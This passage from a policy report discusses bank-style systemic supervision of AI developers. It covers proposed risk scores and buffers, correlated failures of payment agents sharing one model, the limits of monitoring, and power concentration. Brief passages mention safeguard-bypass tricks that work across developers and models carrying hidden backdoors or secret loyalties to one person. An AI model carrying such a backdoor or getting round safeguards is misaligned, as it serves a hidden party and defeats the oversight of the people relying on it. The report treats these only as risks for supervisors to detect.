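| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Score | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

In this example, the strictest rules start at 5 × 10²⁵. The coordinator uses the cautious estimate, so those rules apply to the agent. If the developer had disclosed more, the ranges might have been narrower and the agent might have avoided those rules, so developers would have a reason to be open.

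A second score counts the hours that experts have spent testing the model, with a discount for testers who work for the developer or have limited access. The agent's 1,680 hours count as 588, below the 1,000 required. A third score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and the agent scores 0.62, below the required 0.75. The developer would have to cut the agent's link to other products and give it no new users or tools until independent evaluators had tested it. Mehta chose these thresholds for illustration.

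An auditor could calculate most of this from one system. Mehta acknowledges that the scores are computed for each model and become macroprudential only when the coordinator combines them. A total would hide shared weaknesses, as it did for the ten banks that owned the same bond, so the coordinator would also track what developers have in common. This includes starting models, training data, cloud providers and staff who move from one developer to another. The coordinator would raise an alarm if, for example, the same trick for bypassing safeguards worked on systems from two developers.

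The main score has another weakness as a measure of the whole sector, because it compares each model with the current leader. Suppose the most widely used model has 100 million users and a rival has 50 million, which gives the rival a reach of 0.5. If both double their users, the rival's reach stays at 0.5 and neither model's score changes, even though twice as many people now depend on them. Mehta considers the moving scale an advantage because it keeps up with the industry. A supervisor worried about society's dependence on AI would also need an absolute measure, such as the number of users or the number of businesses that couldn't operate without the model.

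The scheme also includes a version of the countercyclical buffer. Requirements would tighten when the leading developers' combined scores rose quickly or their models passed warning levels on dangerous-capability tests, and would loosen when progress slowed. The coordinator could depart from these signals but would have to explain publicly why. Growth in the combined scores would mostly reflect training compute, because the moving scale does not register increases in autonomy or reach shared by all developers.

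### Watching is not enough

A supervisor might detect a shared weakness and still be unable to prevent the harm. Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that monitoring can't remove the system-wide part of the risk from AI agents. They define that part as harm that is irreversible and that is shared because many agents run on the same model.

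Suppose 1,000 payment agents all run on one model, which has a 1% chance per year of a serious fault that would make them all fail together. Adding more agents that use the same model doesn't reduce that chance, and neither does an alarm that sounds after the agents have sent irrevocable payments. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only measures taken in advance can lower this risk, such as barring agents from making irrevocable payments or limiting how many firms depend on one model.

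Their proof assumes that no reviewer can stop an irreversible action before it takes effect. This is true of some actions, but a bank can often make time for review. If it holds large payments for an hour, a monitor has time to cancel the bad ones. The delay is itself a measure taken in advance, so the example fits their broader argument, but it also means that monitoring can be valuable once a delay is in place.

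Monitoring can also limit how much damage accumulates. If each of the 1,000 agents wrongly sends €5,000 a minute, stopping them after one minute instead of ten reduces the loss from €50 million to €5 million. Nagaraj and Lee's result concerns the chance of an irreversible disaster, which a fast shutdown doesn't change.

Limits on sharing also have a drawback, because they can move some agents to less reliable models. Suppose a regulator allows any one model to run at most a quarter of the payment agents. If the best model has a 1% chance of a fault each year and the three alternatives each have a 2% chance, the average number of failing agents rises from 10 to 17.5 a year. But the chance that all 1,000 fail together drops from 1% to about one in 12 million, if the models' faults are independent. As with Wagner's two banks, the better choice depends on how much worse it is for all the agents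 to fail at once than separately.

Nagaraj and Lee show that even agents that don't share a model can start to fail together if they copy one another more under stress. A regulator would then need to change how the agents interact as well as diversify the models, for instance by limiting which agents can act on one another's messages. Nagaraj and Lee's figures are illustrative, so a regulator can't use them to set any of these limits. Finding the right limits would also require data on which firms use which models, so a supervisor would still have to monitor the sector to prevent the risk.

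### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

Capital is the central tool of bank supervision, and AI has no agreed equivalent. A bank's equity can absorb losses up to its size, whether they come from bonds, mortgages or fraud. Nagaraj and Lee give several reasons why AI safeguards don't work this way. One session with an AI agent might lose money, leak customers' data and break a rule, and there is no accepted way to convert these harms into a single number. Safeguards also aren't interchangeable, because staff who review an agent's actions can't make a leaked file secret again. Finally, some harms are irreversible, so no reserve of any size can undo them.

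Mehta replies that the scheme copies the purpose of bank rules, not their form. Its buffers are extra testing, isolation from networks and limits on new users, all of which should increase with the danger. This is a fair answer to the complaint that AI has nothing like money to set aside, but it doesn't settle how much testing is enough, since nobody knows how much risk another 400 hours of testing removes.

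Cecchetti and colleagues suggest "skin-in-the-game" requirements, somewhat like capital requirements, under which AI providers would bear part of the loss from harm their systems cause. A provider that had to hold €1 billion for compensation, for example, would have a stronger reason to be careful and could pay customers who lost money. The law would first have to make clear who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, and money would still be a poor remedy for some of the damage.

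Multiplying average risk factors can also understate the expected loss if the factors rise together. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the loan they would lose and the amount outstanding. For an AI agent, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the chance of a harmful action, its severity and how far it reaches. But a skilled attacker can raise all three at once. In one of their simulations, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the three averages.

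Supervisors also lack common reports from AI developers. Mehta notes that banks had been reporting to their regulators for decades before anyone could measure how closely the largest were connected, and admits that equivalent measurements for AI don't exist. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot that lawmakers could later make compulsory. The two US government agencies suggested as coordinators can't currently force anyone to report, and the federal government has moved away from AI regulation.

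DORA is a more encouraging precedent. The EU authorities published their first list of critical suppliers less than a year after the law took effect, using the registers that financial firms had to submit. Listing suppliers is much easier than measuring a model's autonomy, but this speed suggests that a simple register of who uses which AI model needn't take decades to build.

Supervisors have few past AI crises to learn from, which is a serious problem because measures of systemic risk perform badly even with plenty of data. CoVaR, for example, confidently identified only 6% of the risky firms in Danielsson and colleagues' test. Mehta proposes exercises in which one team simulates an attack or a sudden advance at several developers while another responds. These would show how quickly reports reach the right people, but not how often such events occur. Supervisors could learn something about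 frequency from ordinary outages, which are more common than disasters and can reveal which firms tend to have outages at the same time.

Supervisors would also have less time to act on AI than on banking. Mehta expects AI capabilities to change over weeks or quarters, while credit booms last for years. The Bank of England's system-wide exercises take more than a year, so the results of a similar exercise for AI might describe models that most firms had already replaced. If prevention fails in banking, a central bank can lend money to stop a panic, but no institution has an equivalent way to stop a harmful AI system that has spread.

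Developers would also have a reason to manipulate their scores. Banks have done this by choosing favourable assumptions when they calculate how risky their own assets are. International rules now set a floor. If the standard method gives risk-weighted assets of 100, a bank can't report less than 72.5, even if its own model produces a lower figure. Mehta would similarly give evaluators standard tables for autonomy and reach, publish the developer's own score next to the standard one, and let outside auditors check both. Single-system audits would still be necessary, because errors in individual scores would carry over into the sector's total.

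Mehta accepts that a sceptic could see the whole scheme as estimates built on estimates, which might give false confidence. Mehta's answer is to treat the scores as instruments that still need testing, which is reasonable as long as nobody uses them to declare the sector safe. Counts of shared suppliers and records of past outages depend on far fewer assumptions, so a new supervisor would do well to start with those.

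### Which risks would a supervisor cover?

Neither the existing regimes nor Mehta's proposal covers all four of the risks that involve many systems.

| Risk | Supervision of critical suppliers in the UK and EU | Mehta's proposed coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated failure | Covers outages at designated suppliers, but shared wrong answers only weakly | Would look for weaknesses and dangerous capabilities that appear at several developers |
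| Monoculture | Registers reveal some shared suppliers | Would track shared models, data and clouds |
| Market concentration | Considers dependence on a supplier, but not whether its prices are fair | Would apply stricter rules to developers with a large share of computing power |
| Power concentration | Outside its purpose | Would cover some routes, such as hidden backdoors |

Supervision could even increase market concentration, since large developers can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. Mehta would reduce this risk by exempting small projects from most of the requirements and giving start-ups a simpler way to comply. Competition authorities would still have to decide whether a developer was abusing its position.

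Political power is the hardest of the four to include. Mehta would give the strictest treatment to developers whose failure or compromise would have serious consequences for the rest of the AI industry. But a developer can become politically dangerous without failing. Its executives could use systems that work perfectly to gain control over a government, and that definition would not require the coordinator to act.

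Parts of the scheme would still help. Developers would have to report backdoors, which could expose a model's hidden loyalty to one person. The focus on internal systems would also give the government some idea of what a company's leaders can do with models that nobody else has. The scheme would not cover a slow loss of citizens' influence through lost jobs and tax revenue, because that loss doesn't depend on any developer's secret model or security breach.

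The coordinator could also create the same danger. Mehta warns that a government could use the reports to spy on developers, force them to build in backdoors or punish those that fell out of political favour. A voluntary scheme set up by one government could pass unchanged to a more hostile one. The proposed safeguards include legal limits on how officials use the data, an oversight board with seats for developers and civil society, court review, and a date on which the scheme expires unless the legislature renews it.

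These safeguards would matter most if the threat came from the head of state. In the US version, the coordinator would refer the most serious cases to the National Security Council, which the president chairs. A report of a hidden loyalty to the president would therefore also have to go to an independent body, such as a congressional committee.
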